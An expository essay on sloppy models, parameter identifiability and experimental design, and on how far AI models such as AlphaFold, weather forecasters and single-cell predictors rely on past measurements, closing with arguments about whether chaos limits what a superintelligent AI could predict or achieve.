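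The results of past chance events are easier to obtain, because biologists can often read them directly. For example, a laboratory can sequence a whole human genome in about a day. But biologists cannot recover history that left no trace, such as the genes of most species that died out millions of years ago.

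## Sloppy models: how few parameters a prediction needs

A human cell contains thousands of quantities that evolution set, such as the speed at which one protein switches on another. Biologists can calculate very few of them and have measured only some inside living cells. Biology would be extremely slow if every prediction about a cell required all these contingent parameters. But many models with dozens of unknown constants make predictions that depend strongly on only a few combinations of those constants. Researchers call these sloppy models.

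One such model describes how rat cells respond to growth factors, proteins that tell cells to divide or specialise. It has 48 unknown parameters, which Kevin Brown and colleagues fitted all at once to 68 data points from 14 experiments. *Universally Sloppy Parameter Sensitivities in Systems Biology Models* (Gutenkunst, Waterfall and colleagues, 2007) reports that the data left every parameter uncertain by more than a factor of 50. Yet the model made precise predictions about how the cells would behave when researchers interfered with them, and experiments confirmed some of these predictions.

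### Two fading dyes

A model with only two parameters can behave in the same way. Suppose a solution contains one gram each of two dyes that fade in sunlight, and an instrument measures only the total amount of unfaded dye. After t hours, the total in grams is

y(t) = e^(−at) + e^(−bt),

where a and b are the rates at which the dyes fade. The true rates are 1.1 and 0.9 per hour. The instrument takes readings after one, two and three hours, each with a typical error of 0.01 grams.

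| Rates (per hour) | After 1 hour | After 2 hours | After 3 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.10 and 0.90 (true) | 0.739 g | 0.276 g | 0.104 g |
| 0.99 and 0.99 | 0.743 g | 0.276 g | 0.103 g |
| 1.23 and 0.82 | 0.733 g | 0.279 g | 0.110 g |
| 1.20 and 1.00 | 0.669 g | 0.226 g | 0.077 g |

The totals in the second and third rows differ from the true totals by less than the instrument's typical error, so the readings can't rule them out. If one dye fades faster and the other more slowly, the two changes almost cancel. In the last row both dyes fade faster, and the instrument easily detects the change.

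The Fisher information matrix measures how much a set of data can reveal about each parameter and each combination of parameters. Its entry for parameters θⱼ and θₖ is

Fⱼₖ = Σᵢ (1/σᵢ²)(∂yᵢ/∂θⱼ)(∂yᵢ/∂θₖ),

where yᵢ is the model's prediction for measurement i and σᵢ is the typical error of that measurement. The derivative ∂yᵢ/∂θⱼ is the rate at which the prediction changes when θⱼ changes slightly. Data therefore contain a lot of information about a parameter if small changes in it would shift the predicted readings by much more than the measurement error.

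For a model with n parameters, the matrix has n eigenvectors, each an independent combination of the parameters with its own eigenvalue λ. The typical error in estimating a combination from the data is about 1/√λ. *Think before you fit* (2025) explains that stiff combinations, which have large eigenvalues, largely determine the model's behaviour and are easy to estimate, while sloppy combinations, which have small eigenvalues, are very hard to estimate.

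For the dyes, the matrix entries are 1,722 for a alone, 3,152 for b alone and 2,309 for the two together, and the eigenvalues are about 4,850 and 20. The stiff combination, 0.59a + 0.81b, has an error of 0.014 per hour, and the sloppy one, 0.81a − 0.59b, has an error of about 0.2. The readings therefore put the average rate at 1.00 ± 0.03 per hour, but the difference between the rates at 0.2 ± 0.3.

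These errors are approximate because the matrix assumes that predictions change in proportion to the parameters. The full formula gives a difference between 0 and about 0.4. *Parameter Identifiability beyond the Fisher Information Approximation in Data-Driven Modeling* (2026) likewise found that the matrix can greatly overestimate the uncertainty of parameters in biological models.

Eigenvalues also depend on the choice of units. Expressing a rate in kilohertz instead of hertz changes them without changing any prediction, as Transtrum, Machta and colleagues point out in *Sloppiness and Emergent Theories in Physics, Biology, and Beyond* (2015). Researchers therefore usually work with the logarithms of the parameters, so that changes are measured in relative terms.

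### Seventeen models of cells

Gutenkunst and colleagues calculated these eigenvalues for 17 published models of biological processes, such as daily rhythms, metabolism and cell division. The models had from about ten to more than 200 parameters, and all 17 were sloppy. In all but one, the largest eigenvalue was more than a million times the smallest, so the sloppiest combination of parameters was over 1,000 times as uncertain as the stiffest after fitting to the data. The eigenvalues were spread roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale, with no clear gap between important and unimportant combinations.

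More data of the same kind would not have determined most of the parameters. Gutenkunst and colleagues considered an ideal case with 100 data points, each accurate to 10%, for every parameter. In most of the models, many parameters would still have been uncertain by more than 100%.

Measuring each parameter separately can be even less efficient. One prediction of the growth-factor model, the activity of a protein called ERK after researchers blocked part of the signalling network, depended on 24 of the 48 parameters. To predict the activity about as precisely from separate measurements, biologists would have to measure all 24 to within 25%, which would be difficult for even one parameter in a living cell. For about 18 of the 24, knowing that one parameter only to within a thousandfold range could make the prediction useless, even if biologists had measured the other 23.

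Fitting all the parameters together works better because measurements of the whole system's behaviour directly limit the stiff combinations, which also control the prediction. A sloppy model still needs experiments, but it can need far fewer. Brown and colleagues needed 68 data points about the cells' behaviour, rather than separate measurements of 48 reaction rates.

A model with fewer parameters can sometimes predict just as well. Transtrum and colleagues describe a method that finds the sloppiest combination of parameters, varies it until some parameters become zero or infinite, and removes what no longer matters. Repeating this reduced the growth-factor model from 48 parameters to 12 and from 29 equations to 6. The smaller model fitted the same data and made the same predictions. One of its parameters combines seven of the original ones, so biologists can still trace how a change in one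 protein would affect the result.

In ecology's standard model of how species affect each other's numbers, N species require N(N + 1) parameters, or 10,100 for a hundred species. *Scarce Data, Noisy Inferences, and Overfitting* (2025) found that this model is sloppy too, and that simpler versions can predict about as well.

### Why microscopic detail drops out

Physicists can often explain why so few combinations of parameters matter. *Parameter Space Compression Underlies Emergent Theories and Predictive Models* (Machta, Chachra and colleagues, 2013) studies particles that hop at random along a line. At each step, a particle can stay where it is or move up to three places either way, so the model has seven parameters, one for each possible move. After one step, an observer can measure all seven equally well by counting how many particles made each move.

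After many steps, most of this information has disappeared. Suppose particles of one kind move one place left or right, with a 40% probability for each direction, and otherwise stay. Particles of another kind move one or two places in either direction, with an 8% probability for each of the four moves, and otherwise stay. After one step, 20% of the first kind and 68% of the second are at their starting place. After 100 steps, the figures are 4.45% and 4.47%.

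The two kinds become so similar because their steps have the same average and variance. The distribution of a sum of many independent steps approaches a bell curve whose centre and width depend only on those two numbers, which correspond physically to the drift and the diffusion constant. Other differences between the hopping rules fade as the number of steps grows. We can therefore predict how a drop of ink spreads in water from a measured diffusion constant, without knowing the angle between the atoms in a water molecule, but we can't work out that angle from the spreading.

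Machta and colleagues found something similar in a model of a magnet, a grid of atoms that each point up or down. The model has 13 parameters, for the external magnetic field and the interactions between nearby atoms. They studied it at the critical temperature, where it loses its magnetism. When they used the directions of all the atoms as data, many of the parameters mattered. When they used only widely spaced atoms, two combinations of parameters still mattered, one for the external field and one for how far the temperature is from its critical value. In both models sloppiness came from coarse-graining, which also made some complicated cellular automata predictable.

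Few parameters can be enough for other reasons. Lattice QCD needs only a handful of inputs because the theory has few parameters. In machine learning, the reason can be the structure of the data, according to *An Analytical Characterization of Sloppiness in Neural Networks* (Mao, Griniasty and colleagues, 2025). The paper discusses image-recognition networks with between 600,000 and 50 million weights, or adjustable numbers. Although the networks had different designs, their predictions changed in similar ways during training, and 50 numbers were enough to capture 98% of the differences between those predictions.

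Such networks can fit random labels, so a lack of flexibility cannot explain this. Mao and colleagues argue that a few patterns account for most of the variation in the images, and have proved corresponding results for simpler, linear models. A model with millions of weights may therefore need far fewer independent facts than it has weights, if its data have the same structure.

Transtrum and colleagues suggest that sloppiness is why the world is comprehensible. In *Sloppy Models, Renormalization Group Realism, and the Success of Science*, the philosopher Freeborn (2023) argues that it can explain only a small part of science's success. Chaotic systems support his caution, because they amplify small differences instead of averaging them out.

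### Can experiments fix every parameter?

The biggest dispute about sloppy models is whether their parameters are unknowable in practice or biologists have simply done the wrong experiments. In *Sloppy Models, Parameter Uncertainty, and the Role of Experimental Design*, Apgar, Witmer and colleagues (2010) used the same growth-factor model to simulate 164,500 possible experiments, varying the doses of growth factors and making up to three proteins 100 times more or less abundant. The best single experiment fixed 29 of the 48 parameter combinations to within 10%. Five experiments together fixed all 48 combinations and every individual parameter.

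The five experiments worked because each provided information that the others lacked. When Apgar and colleagues instead combined the experiments that were best individually, even 20 were not enough.

A simple enzyme reaction shows why the choice matters. Its speed is proportional to kS/(K + S), where S is the concentration of the molecule the enzyme acts on and k and K are constants. Suppose one enzyme has k = 10 and K = 100, and another has k = 20 and K = 200. At S = 1, the formula gives 0.0990 for the first and 0.0995 for the second, because only the ratio k/K matters when S is small. At S = 1,000, it gives 9.1 and 16.7, which are easy to tell apart. Some of the five experiments raised concentrations in this way.

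Chachra, Transtrum and Sethna (2011) replied that part of the improvement came from using far more data. Apgar and colleagues had assumed 100 readings over time for every molecule in the model. In his lecture slides *Optimal Experimental Design*, Transtrum (2017) puts this at about 200 times as many measurements as Brown's group had. He adds that the eigenvalues still spanned five orders of magnitude, but that the main conclusions of Apgar and colleagues stood. Hagen, Apgar and colleagues (2011) answered that the parameters are knowable in principle, and that their uncertainty depends on the set of experiments.

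Transtrum's group later raised a more serious objection. A model always leaves out some details, and experiments that expose every parameter can also expose those omissions. White, Tolman and colleagues tested this in *The Limitations of Model-Based Experimental Design and Parameter Estimation in Sloppy Systems* (2016), using a more detailed, 70-parameter version of the model as a stand-in for a real cell. They simulated the five experiments with it, then fitted the 48-parameter model to the results.

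The simpler model could not fit the 7,000 data points. The squared errors, measured in units of the expected noise, should have added up to about 7,000, but the total was never below 96,000. The parameters still looked fairly certain, to within about 40%, but the predictions were so uncertain that they covered almost the whole possible range of protein activity. The same model had predicted well after fitting Brown's original data, which did not depend on the details missing from the model.

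White and colleagues found the same problem with real experiments on how intestinal cells repair their DNA after radiation. A six-parameter model fitted 19 experiments reasonably well. The researchers then added experiments chosen to determine its parameters, and the model no longer fitted the full set of 35. The new data suggested that repair happens at several rates, which the model did not allow for.

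Apgar and colleagues were therefore right that sloppiness does not make parameters unknowable, but their five experiments would determine the parameters only if the model were complete enough. A bad fit can still be useful because it shows that the model is missing something. A very capable AI could help propose what to add and choose the next experiments. Choosing them can be cheap, since the calculations by Apgar and colleagues took about 800 processor-hours, or about $32 at four cents an hour. Growing the cells and making the measurements would take much longer.

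### Old data and new questions

Whether a parameter matters also depends on when and how someone measures the system. Kumar, Parimi and colleagues (2026), in *Why the Swing Parameters Are Sloppy*, studied a model of an electricity generator with 11 parameters. One is the inertia of the spinning rotor, its resistance to changes in speed. Inertia is the easiest parameter to estimate from data covering the first two seconds after a disturbance, but one of the two hardest to estimate from data covering three to five seconds after it.

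A disturbance makes the rotor swing back and forth, but the swinging dies out within about a second. Later data show only slower electrical changes, which hardly depend on inertia. An engineer with only the later data could therefore predict those slow changes well but not the first swing after a new disturbance.

A new intervention, such as separating the two dyes, can cause the same difficulty. Suppose the chemist wants to know how much of one gram of the faster-fading dye would be left after three hours if it were in the solution alone. The true answer is 0.037 grams, but the first three pairs of rates in the table, which the readings can't rule out, give answers from 0.025 to 0.051 grams. For the total in the original mixture after an hour and a half, the same three pairs give 0.450 to 0.453 grams. The predictions for the single dye vary more because they depend much more on the difference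 between the two rates.

*Physics-constrained differentiable causal discovery of constitutive mechanisms through boundary value problems* (2026) uses simulated tests to compare computer models of how a material responds to its climate. Models trained on ordinary observations had errors of 2.9 to 3.6% under conditions like those in their training data, but 12.5 to 18.4% in an unfamiliar hot, humid climate. Models trained on data from deliberate interventions had errors of 2.0 to 2.3% in both cases.

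Apgar and colleagues warn that predictions of a drug's effects could likewise be badly wrong if they depend on parameter combinations that earlier experiments did not determine. The growth-factor model's successful predictions show that this does not happen with every intervention, but a good fit to old data is not enough to identify which interventions a model will predict badly. It is also weak evidence that the model has the right mechanism, since very different parameter values can fit equally well. *Simulating is not always understanding* (2026) therefore calls sloppiness "a friend of prediction" but a possible obstacle to understanding.

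### When a missing constant matters

A missing constant matters if the values consistent with existing knowledge give predictions that differ by more than the acceptable error. Any test of this must let the other parameters vary too, because their changes may offset the effect of changing the constant.

Kurniawan, Neilsen and colleagues (2024), in *An information-matching approach to optimal experimental design and active learning*, turned this idea into a calculation. F is the Fisher matrix for the available data, and J is a second matrix, calculated in the same way from the desired predictions and the largest acceptable error in each. The data are sufficient if F − J has no negative eigenvalues. Every combination of parameters that affects the predictions is then known precisely enough, and the others can remain unknown.

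They used this rule to choose data for a 15-parameter model of the forces between atoms in molybdenum disulfide, a material made of thin layers. The goal was to predict, with an error of about 10%, how the material's energy changes as a layer stretches or compresses. Out of 2,000 available arrangements of the atoms, seven provided enough information. These data came from quantum calculations, but the same method works for physical instruments. In a simulated search for two sources of sound in shallow water, sensors at 5% of the possible positions were enough.

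Calculating F does not require the results of the measurements, so an AI system could find out which experiments a prediction requires before anyone carries them out. It would first need rough estimates of the parameters, because the matrix changes with their values. It would also need a model that includes everything relevant. A constant that the model leaves out does not appear in either matrix, so a prediction for very different conditions should be tested at least once under those conditions.

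## What learned scientific models owe to past measurements

AI models can now predict many results that scientists once had to get by experiment. AlphaFold, from Google DeepMind, predicts a protein's three-dimensional structure from its sequence within minutes, while determining one structure in a laboratory can take years. AlphaFold learned from structures that biologists had already measured, so its success may show how much people can get out of old experiments rather than refute the idea that such results have to be measured.

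The training data for scientific models come from three main sources:

- Measured records, such as protein structures from X-ray crystallography.
- Computed data, such as molecular energies calculated with approximate quantum mechanics.
- Measurements combined with a physical model, such as the ERA5 weather records.

Only computed data could free a model from experiments entirely, and even they usually depend on some measurements.

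### AlphaFold and the Protein Data Bank

Biologists have been adding structures to the Protein Data Bank since 1971. It now holds more than 230,000, according to *Protein Data Bank (PDB)*, a history of the archive. *Impact*, an economic analysis by the archive's US operator, RCSB PDB, assumes that repeating the experiments would cost an average of $100,000 per structure. At that price, replacing the archive would cost about $23 billion.

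*Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) reports a blind test of the second version, AlphaFold2, on newly measured, unpublished structures. Its median error was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom, compared with 2.8 ångströms for the next best method. AlphaFold2 had therefore learned something that carries over to new proteins.

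AlphaFold2 relies on a second set of measurements, the sequences of related proteins. If two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a mutation that makes one larger may prevent the protein from folding properly unless the other becomes smaller. The two positions therefore tend to change together over millions of years, and a program that compares many related sequences can infer that they are close. AlphaFold2 searches databases with billions of sequences for relatives of each protein, and its accuracy falls substantially when it finds fewer than about 30 related sequences.

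In *OpenFold*, Ahdritz, Bouatta and colleagues (2024) rebuilt AlphaFold2 and trained it on subsets of its original data to find out how many measured structures such a model needs. The table gives their scores after short training runs. A score of 1 means that all distances between nearby parts of the protein are right. Full training raises the score to about 0.90.

| Structures used for training | Score |
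|---|---|
| Full set, about 132,000 | 0.83 |
| 10,000 chosen at random | 0.81 |
| 1,000 chosen at random | 0.64 |
| About 6,400, from 10% of known fold types | 0.68 |
| 2,000, from 5% of known fold types | 0.57 |
| 15,400, made up mostly of helices | 0.69 |

At $100,000 each, 10,000 structures would cost $1 billion and the full set $13 billion, so most of the spending was unnecessary for this level of accuracy. The first version of AlphaFold, trained on more than 100,000 structures, had a median score of 0.62 in an earlier contest. The new design did about as well with 1,000 structures, which is good evidence that a better method can replace a lot of data.

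Training on the 6,400 structures from a tenth of the fold types gave worse results than training on 5,000 chosen at random, so variety mattered more than quantity. Even so, the model trained mostly on helices (spiral stretches of protein) did fairly well on proteins that also contain flat sheets, probably because it learned from small local patterns rather than whole folds.

However, all these versions still had the full databases of related sequences. Ahdritz and colleagues point out that these sequences already contain a lot of information about structure, and that AlphaFold2's design may not work for problems without a similar evolutionary record. RNA is a harder case and has less data, since the archive held only 1,664 RNA structures at the time. *Limits of deep-learning-based RNA prediction methods* found that RNA predictions also tend to improve with more related sequences.

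Some proteins switch between two very different folds, and AlphaFold2 may need both in its training data to predict them. *Fold-switching proteins push the boundaries of conformational ensemble prediction* describes CFold, a version of AlphaFold2 trained without the alternative shapes of proteins. CFold predicted 57% of the missing shapes correctly, mostly those that differed little from the shape it was trained on, but it consistently failed on proteins that switch folds.

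AlphaFold2 shows that biologists don't have to measure every protein structure. Researchers have used it to predict the structures of hundreds of millions of proteins, more than a thousand for each structure in its training data. But it learned from measured structures rather than calculating from first principles, so it does not show that anyone could have made these predictions without those measurements.

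### The 10³⁰-year estimate

Before computers, forecasters sometimes looked for a past day with similar weather and predicted that the weather would develop as it had then. According to *Why Past ENSO Cases Aren’t the Key to Predicting the Current Case*, the meteorologist Huug van den Dool calculated in 1994 that this method would need a record of about 10³⁰ years to find two weather patterns over a large area, such as the Northern Hemisphere, that match to within the error of the observations.

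A simplified example shows where such a number comes from. Suppose 33 independent features describe the hemisphere's weather, and a random past day has a one in ten chance of matching today in each. Its chance of matching in all 33 is one in 10³³, so a forecaster would need about 10³³ days of records, or 3 × 10³⁰ years, to expect one match.

*FuXi* (2023) presents an AI model that forecasts global weather up to 15 days ahead. It was trained on about 54,000 snapshots of past weather, taken every six hours from 1979 to 2015. Other leading models were trained on about 40 years of the same records. According to *Machine Learning for the Physics of Climate* (2024), many researchers had doubted that a model trained on past weather could predict patterns it had never seen.

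Neural networks can learn from past weather without finding a close match for today's. Hassanzadeh and colleagues note that the networks learn a smooth rule that turns the present state into the next one. Van den Dool's calculation was correct, since 40 years of records still contain no close match across a whole hemisphere, but it was a mistake to assume that learning from the past requires one.

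Suppose each of 33 features of tomorrow's weather were a weighted sum of today's 33 features. A forecaster who knew this could work out the weights from 33 pairs of consecutive days, if the measurements were accurate, and then forecast from weather patterns that had never occurred before. Real weather follows a much more complicated rule, so models need far more than 33 examples. But the rule is the same every day, so every past day provides information about it, even if the weather that day was very different from today's.

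Hassanzadeh and colleagues suggest several other reasons why the estimate was so far off. The coarse-graining that removes the butterfly effect from the models also makes errors grow more slowly, so a looser match might be enough. But even if the chance of a match in each of the 33 features were one in two instead of one in ten, the old method would still need more than 20 million years of records. More importantly, models can apply what they learn from weather in one region to similar weather in another, which gives them many more examples than the record of any one place.

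This also helps with some unprecedented events, because a storm that is new to one city can resemble storms that have occurred elsewhere. Events more extreme than any on record are harder to forecast, and Hassanzadeh and colleagues cite evidence that physics-based models still forecast record-breaking extremes better than AI models do.

The AI models also depend on physics-based models, because ERA5 fills the gaps between observations with short-range forecasts from physics-based models, as *The rise of data-driven weather forecasting* (2023) explains. The AI models' success with 40 years of data therefore does not show that 40 years of raw measurements would have been enough.

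### Predicting how cells respond to genetic changes

Biologists want to know how switching a gene on or off affects all the other genes in a cell. Several groups have trained large models on measurements of gene activity in millions of single cells, hoping the models would learn enough about cells to predict the results of new experiments.

Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, tested five such models and two other deep-learning models. They used data from an experiment on leukaemia cells in which researchers had increased the activity of 100 single genes and 124 pairs of genes. The models trained on the data for all the single genes and half the pairs, then predicted the effects of the other pairs.

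For comparison, they used a rule that assumes the two genes act independently:

y_AB = y_A + y_B − y_0,

where y is the logarithm of another gene's activity, the subscripts show which genes the researchers activated, and y_0 is the value in untreated cells. If activating gene A doubles the other gene's activity and activating gene B triples it, the rule predicts a sixfold increase. It uses no data on pairs at all, yet every one of the deep-learning models had a substantially larger error.

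The rule is hard to beat because genes often act nearly independently. Out of 124,000 combinations of a gene pair and an affected gene, only 5,035 differed detectably from the rule's prediction. The rule misses these exceptions by definition, and none of the models found them better than a baseline that always predicts no change from untreated cells.

In another test, the models had to predict the effect of changing a gene that was never changed in their training data. None consistently did better than predicting the average effect of all the other changes. A simple linear model did, after learning from the same kind of experiment in a different type of cell. Training on millions of undisturbed cells helped very little. As with the sloppy models, observations of a system's ordinary behaviour can leave out the information needed to predict the effect of an intervention.

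These tests covered only four data sets, all from cell lines that grow indefinitely in the laboratory, but other groups have found similar results. In *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness*, Wong, Hill and Moccia (2025) found a simple method that beat the best deep-learning models. *Systema* reports that averages did about as well as established methods across ten data sets. However, the review *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data* describes the question as open, because large models do better on some newer measures of accuracy.

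In November 2026, the Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, announced the results of its second Virtual Cell Challenge, which scores predictions against unpublished experiments. Illumina, which makes DNA-sequencing machines, beat about 1,500 competitors (Illumina, 2026). It combined a new algorithm with its Billion Cell Atlas, which records the effects of genetic changes in more than 200 types of cell. DeepTech深科技's *Arc虚拟细胞大赛出结果了，前七名都用真实实验找答案* (2026) reports that the top seven teams all used real experiments.

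The ranking does not show how much of Illumina's success came from the algorithm and how much from the atlas. It fits the 2025 finding that experiments that change genes produce the most useful data, and it suggests that progress in this field still depends on doing more of these experiments.

### Training on computed chemistry

Chemists can produce training data without a laboratory by calculating the energies of molecules with density functional theory (DFT). *The Open Molecules 2025 (OMol25) Dataset, Evaluations, and Models* (Levine, Shuaibi and colleagues, 2025) describes more than 140 million such calculations, covering 83 elements and groups of up to 350 atoms. The calculations took 6.6 billion core-hours, mostly on otherwise idle Meta servers.

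At four cents per core-hour, the OMol25 collection would have cost about $264 million, or roughly $2 per calculation, compared with $100,000 for a measured protein structure. Researchers can also choose what to calculate. While building OMol25, Levine and colleagues trained early models on part of the data and used them to look for areas that needed more. The dataset's gaps include polymers and all elements heavier than bismuth. Models for molecular crystals had to learn mostly from isolated molecules, so other researchers calculated more than 27 million crystal structures, described in *Open Molecular Crystals 2025 (OMC25) Dataset and Models* (2025).

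A model trained on these data predicts the energy of a group of atoms and the force on each atom far faster than DFT can calculate them. How closely it agrees with DFT depends on the task:

| Task | Smallest average error (kcal/mol) |
|---|---|
| Comparing different shapes of the same molecule | 0.06 |
| Total energy of molecules with new chemical formulas | 0.80 |
| Adding or removing an electron | 3.15 |
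| Changing how the electrons' spins line up | 5.69 |

Training one small model on 140 million calculations instead of 4 million reduced its error on the hardest problem, changes in spin, by only about a third, from 11.0 to 7.2 kcal/mol. Levine and colleagues conclude that such tasks require better ways of representing charge and spin, not only larger models.

All these errors are differences from DFT, which is itself an approximation. Suppose DFT typically differs from the true energy by 3 kcal/mol, the model typically differs from DFT by 1 kcal/mol, and the two errors are independent. The model's typical error is then √(3² + 1²), or about 3.2 kcal/mol. Matching DFT perfectly would reduce this only to 3.0. Millions more DFT calculations would not reduce it further, because by the data-processing inequality they contain no information about where DFT is wrong. To get below 3.0, researchers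 would need more accurate calculations or measurements.

OMol25 also depends on measurements, since many of its protein fragments come from experimental structures in the Protein Data Bank. Models trained on it can still spare chemists many new experiments, especially on small organic molecules, where DFT is usually reliable.

### When stored data are enough

Whether old data can answer a new question depends first on whether they cover similar cases. Models that predict binding affinities do much worse on protein families with few known structures, and CFold failed on folds that its training data left out. Testing a model on randomly chosen examples can hide this problem, because most of them will have close relatives in the training data. Setting aside whole protein families or types of fold for testing gives a better idea of how the model will do on unfamiliar cases.

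A learned model can predict cases unlike those it was trained on if the same rules apply to both. The same forces act between atoms in every molecule, and air obeys the same laws over Dubai as over Florida, so measurements of one case help predict many others. Measurements of one gene pair help less with other pairs, because genes share fewer rules. The 19,264 genes measured in the leukaemia experiment could form about 186 million pairs, of which the researchers tested 124. Such a small sample hardly matters if most pairs follow the additive rule, but present models cannot identify the exceptions.

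Noise makes exceptions like these especially hard to learn. To measure how far a pair of genes departs from the additive rule, biologists have to combine four measurements:

y_AB − y_A − y_B + y_0.

If each measurement has an independent error of σ, the result has an error of 2σ. Departures smaller than this are difficult to distinguish from chance, and detecting departures half as large takes four times as many cells. Training on many experiments helps only if the same pattern occurs in several of them. Computed energies have almost no random noise, but DFT's errors affect all of them.

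A very capable AI could probably find shared rules that present models miss, much as AlphaFold2 matched its predecessor with a hundredth of the structures. In cell biology, that might greatly reduce the number of experiments needed. But if nothing in old records depends on what an unusual pair of genes does, the AI could not learn the pair's effect from them. Simulating a whole cell from its atoms is far beyond any computer, so growing the cells and observing them would still be the quickest way to find out.

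## Whether limits on prediction are limits on achievement

People often achieve things without being able to predict what will happen on the way. A sailor who sets out on a three-week Atlantic crossing has a useful weather forecast for only about the first ten days, but she carries storm sails and changes course as new forecasts arrive. Limits on prediction hold back a very capable AI only where it can neither prepare for different outcomes nor adjust as it learns more.

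### From chaos to limits on intelligence

Heninger and Johnson think these limits do restrict what intelligence can achieve. Their argument has three premises:

1. Many of the systems people care about are chaotic, including the weather and probably parts of the human brain.
2. Small uncertainties in a chaotic system grow until prediction fails, and no reasoner can remove them all. Instruments have limited precision, computers round their numbers, and heat, quantum effects and outside forces add further disturbances.
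3. Plans depend on predictions, so intelligence is much less useful where better predictions are impossible.

They accept that a superintelligence would far outperform people at many tasks. They argue only that some tasks have a "low ceiling", which even unlimited intelligence could not raise.

The second premise is well supported, since even a pinball's path becomes unpredictable after a dozen or two bounces. The first must specify a timescale. The solar system is chaotic, but errors in predicting the planets' orbits take millions of years to grow, so engineers can still send a probe to Mars. The third is the weakest, because a planner can often choose a plan that needs no long forecast.

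### Brains and manipulation

Heninger and Johnson suggest that chaos might protect people from manipulation by a superintelligence. If a superintelligence cannot predict how someone will respond, gaining "precise, long-term control" over them will be harder.

Heninger and Johnson's evidence comes mostly from small parts of the nervous system. Single neurons, small networks of neurons and neurons in the sense organs of living animals can all behave either chaotically or non-chaotically. Heninger and Johnson do not know whether the brain amplifies atomic disturbances until they affect a person's actions, or whether some stable level in between stops them. They think chaos probably makes some important aspects of human behaviour unpredictable.

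Even if they are right, most manipulation does not require such predictions. Suppose one person in a thousand falls for a fake message from a bank. A fraudster who sends a million messages can expect about 1,000 victims, give or take 32, without knowing who they will be. A manipulator who wants to influence a particular person can watch how that person responds and adjust. Chaos would make it harder to control someone's exact behaviour long after contact has ended, but that is a small part of what people fear from manipulation.

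Heninger and Johnson also argue that chaos could make it much harder to copy a human brain in software, because a simplified model of a chaotic neuron might not be accurate enough. They conclude that human-level AI could be harder to build than people expect. One objection is that a computer could probably get anything useful that a brain gets from chaos from a random number generator. It may be impossible to reproduce one person's future thoughts exactly, but a machine can be intelligent without doing that. AI companies have since built very capable systems without copying a brain.

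### Plans that need no forecast

A planner can sometimes change the problem so that a difficult prediction is unnecessary. Gwern's *Complexity no Bar to AI* gives the example of warehouse robots. A robot may be worse than a person at navigating, but a company can put lines or barcodes on the floor so that the robot can always determine its location. Good pinball players do something similar when they catch the ball on a flipper. The ball is then in a known position, and the uncertainty from its earlier bounces no longer matters.

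Engineers also use safety margins. Nobody can calculate the strength of a particular steel bar with unrecorded cracks, but suppose tests show that bars of its type break at 100 kilonewtons on average, with a standard deviation of 10. If an engineer never loads a bar beyond 50 kilonewtons, only a bar at least five standard deviations weaker than average would break. If strengths follow a bell curve, about one bar in 3.5 million is that weak. The margin requires roughly twice as much steel, and it relies on measurements of other bars. Very weak bars may also be more common than a bell curve implies.

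Redundancy is another option. If a pump fails on 1% of days, three pumps that fail independently will all fail on the same day only once in a million days. But if a flood disables all three once in 1,000 days, extra pumps barely help, and moving one of them uphill would help more. Chipmakers cannot predict where defects will land, so they put spare rows in memory chips to replace faulty ones.

These methods do not work for every goal. A safety margin cannot make a drug bind to the right protein. Chemists have to find a molecule that binds to it, by calculation or by testing candidates.

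### Controlling chaos with small corrections

Feedback can work even in a fully chaotic system. In *Controlling Chaos* (1990), Edward Ott, Celso Grebogi and James Yorke showed how to hold such a system on a regular path with very small corrections. A chaotic system has many repeating cycles that it could follow forever, but the slightest error takes it off them. Their method has four steps:

1. Choose a cycle. Find out how fast errors grow near it, and how a small change in one adjustable setting affects the system's next state. Past measurements can be enough for this, even if nobody knows the equations.
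2. Wait until the system happens to come close to the cycle.
3. Measure the state, and change the setting by just enough to bring the system back towards the cycle.
4. Measure and correct again at every step.

We can try this on the earlier rule that doubles a number and drops the whole-number part. One of its cycles alternates between 1/3 and 2/3. Suppose a controller can read the number to within 0.001 and can add or subtract up to 0.01 after each doubling. It first has to wait about 100 steps, on average, for the number to come within 0.005 of 1/3 or 2/3.

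Say the number is then 0.336, which is 0.0027 above 1/3. Doubling would put it 0.0053 above 2/3, so the controller subtracts 0.0053. If its reading was off by 0.001, the number misses 2/3 by 0.002, because doubling also doubles the reading error. The controller detects this miss at the next reading and corrects it. From then on, the number stays within 0.002 of the cycle.

A forecaster with equally good readings but no control would lose track of the number after about nine steps. With control, the number's rough position can be predicted a million steps ahead, because the controller will keep it there. This requires continual measurement instead of a long forecast, so if the readings stop, the number leaves the cycle within about eight or nine steps. The controller needs at least one bit of new information per step, the same minimum as for tracking the number without controlling it.

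In systems with several variables, the controller has to correct errors only in the directions in which they grow. William Ditto, Steven Rauseo and Mark Spano tested the method in 1990 on a metal ribbon that swayed chaotically in a magnetic field, and steadied the ribbon with small changes to the field.

Chaos can even reduce the energy needed to control a system, because small pushes have large effects. In the 1980s, NASA used this effect to send an old spacecraft, ISEE-3, to a comet with small amounts of fuel and several passes by the Moon.

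The weather is much harder to control. According to Freeman Dyson's paraphrase, which Gwern quotes, the mathematician John von Neumann hoped to control "all processes that are unstable", including the weather. A controller would have to measure disturbances across the whole atmosphere and counteract them before they grew. People instead build drains and strong roofs, which work whichever day a storm comes.

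Even where forecasts are the only option, a small improvement can be valuable. One more day of warning before a hurricane may require far better measurements, but it can give a city time to evacuate. Gwern similarly argues that a slightly better solution to a hard computing problem can bring a much larger reward.

### Amodei's compressed century

If scientists can often replace prediction with measurement, the remaining question is how much the measurements slow them down. Dario Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), considers an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person and runs as millions of copies. Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, lists five things that would still limit it:

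| Limit | Example |
|---|---|
| Speed of the outside world | Experiments on cells and animals take a certain time |
| Need for data | Particle physicists have many theories but too few results to choose between them |
| Intrinsic complexity | Even a very powerful AI could predict chaotic systems only slightly further ahead |
| Constraints from people | Laws require clinical trials, and people are slow to change their habits |
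| Physical laws | Erasing a bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy |

Despite these limits, Amodei predicts that such an AI could achieve 50 to 100 years of progress in biology in 5 to 10 years. He argues that a few discoveries, about one a year, drive most of the progress, and that many of them could have come sooner. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. The same few people often make several such discoveries, which suggests that the discoveries depend more on skill than on long experiments.

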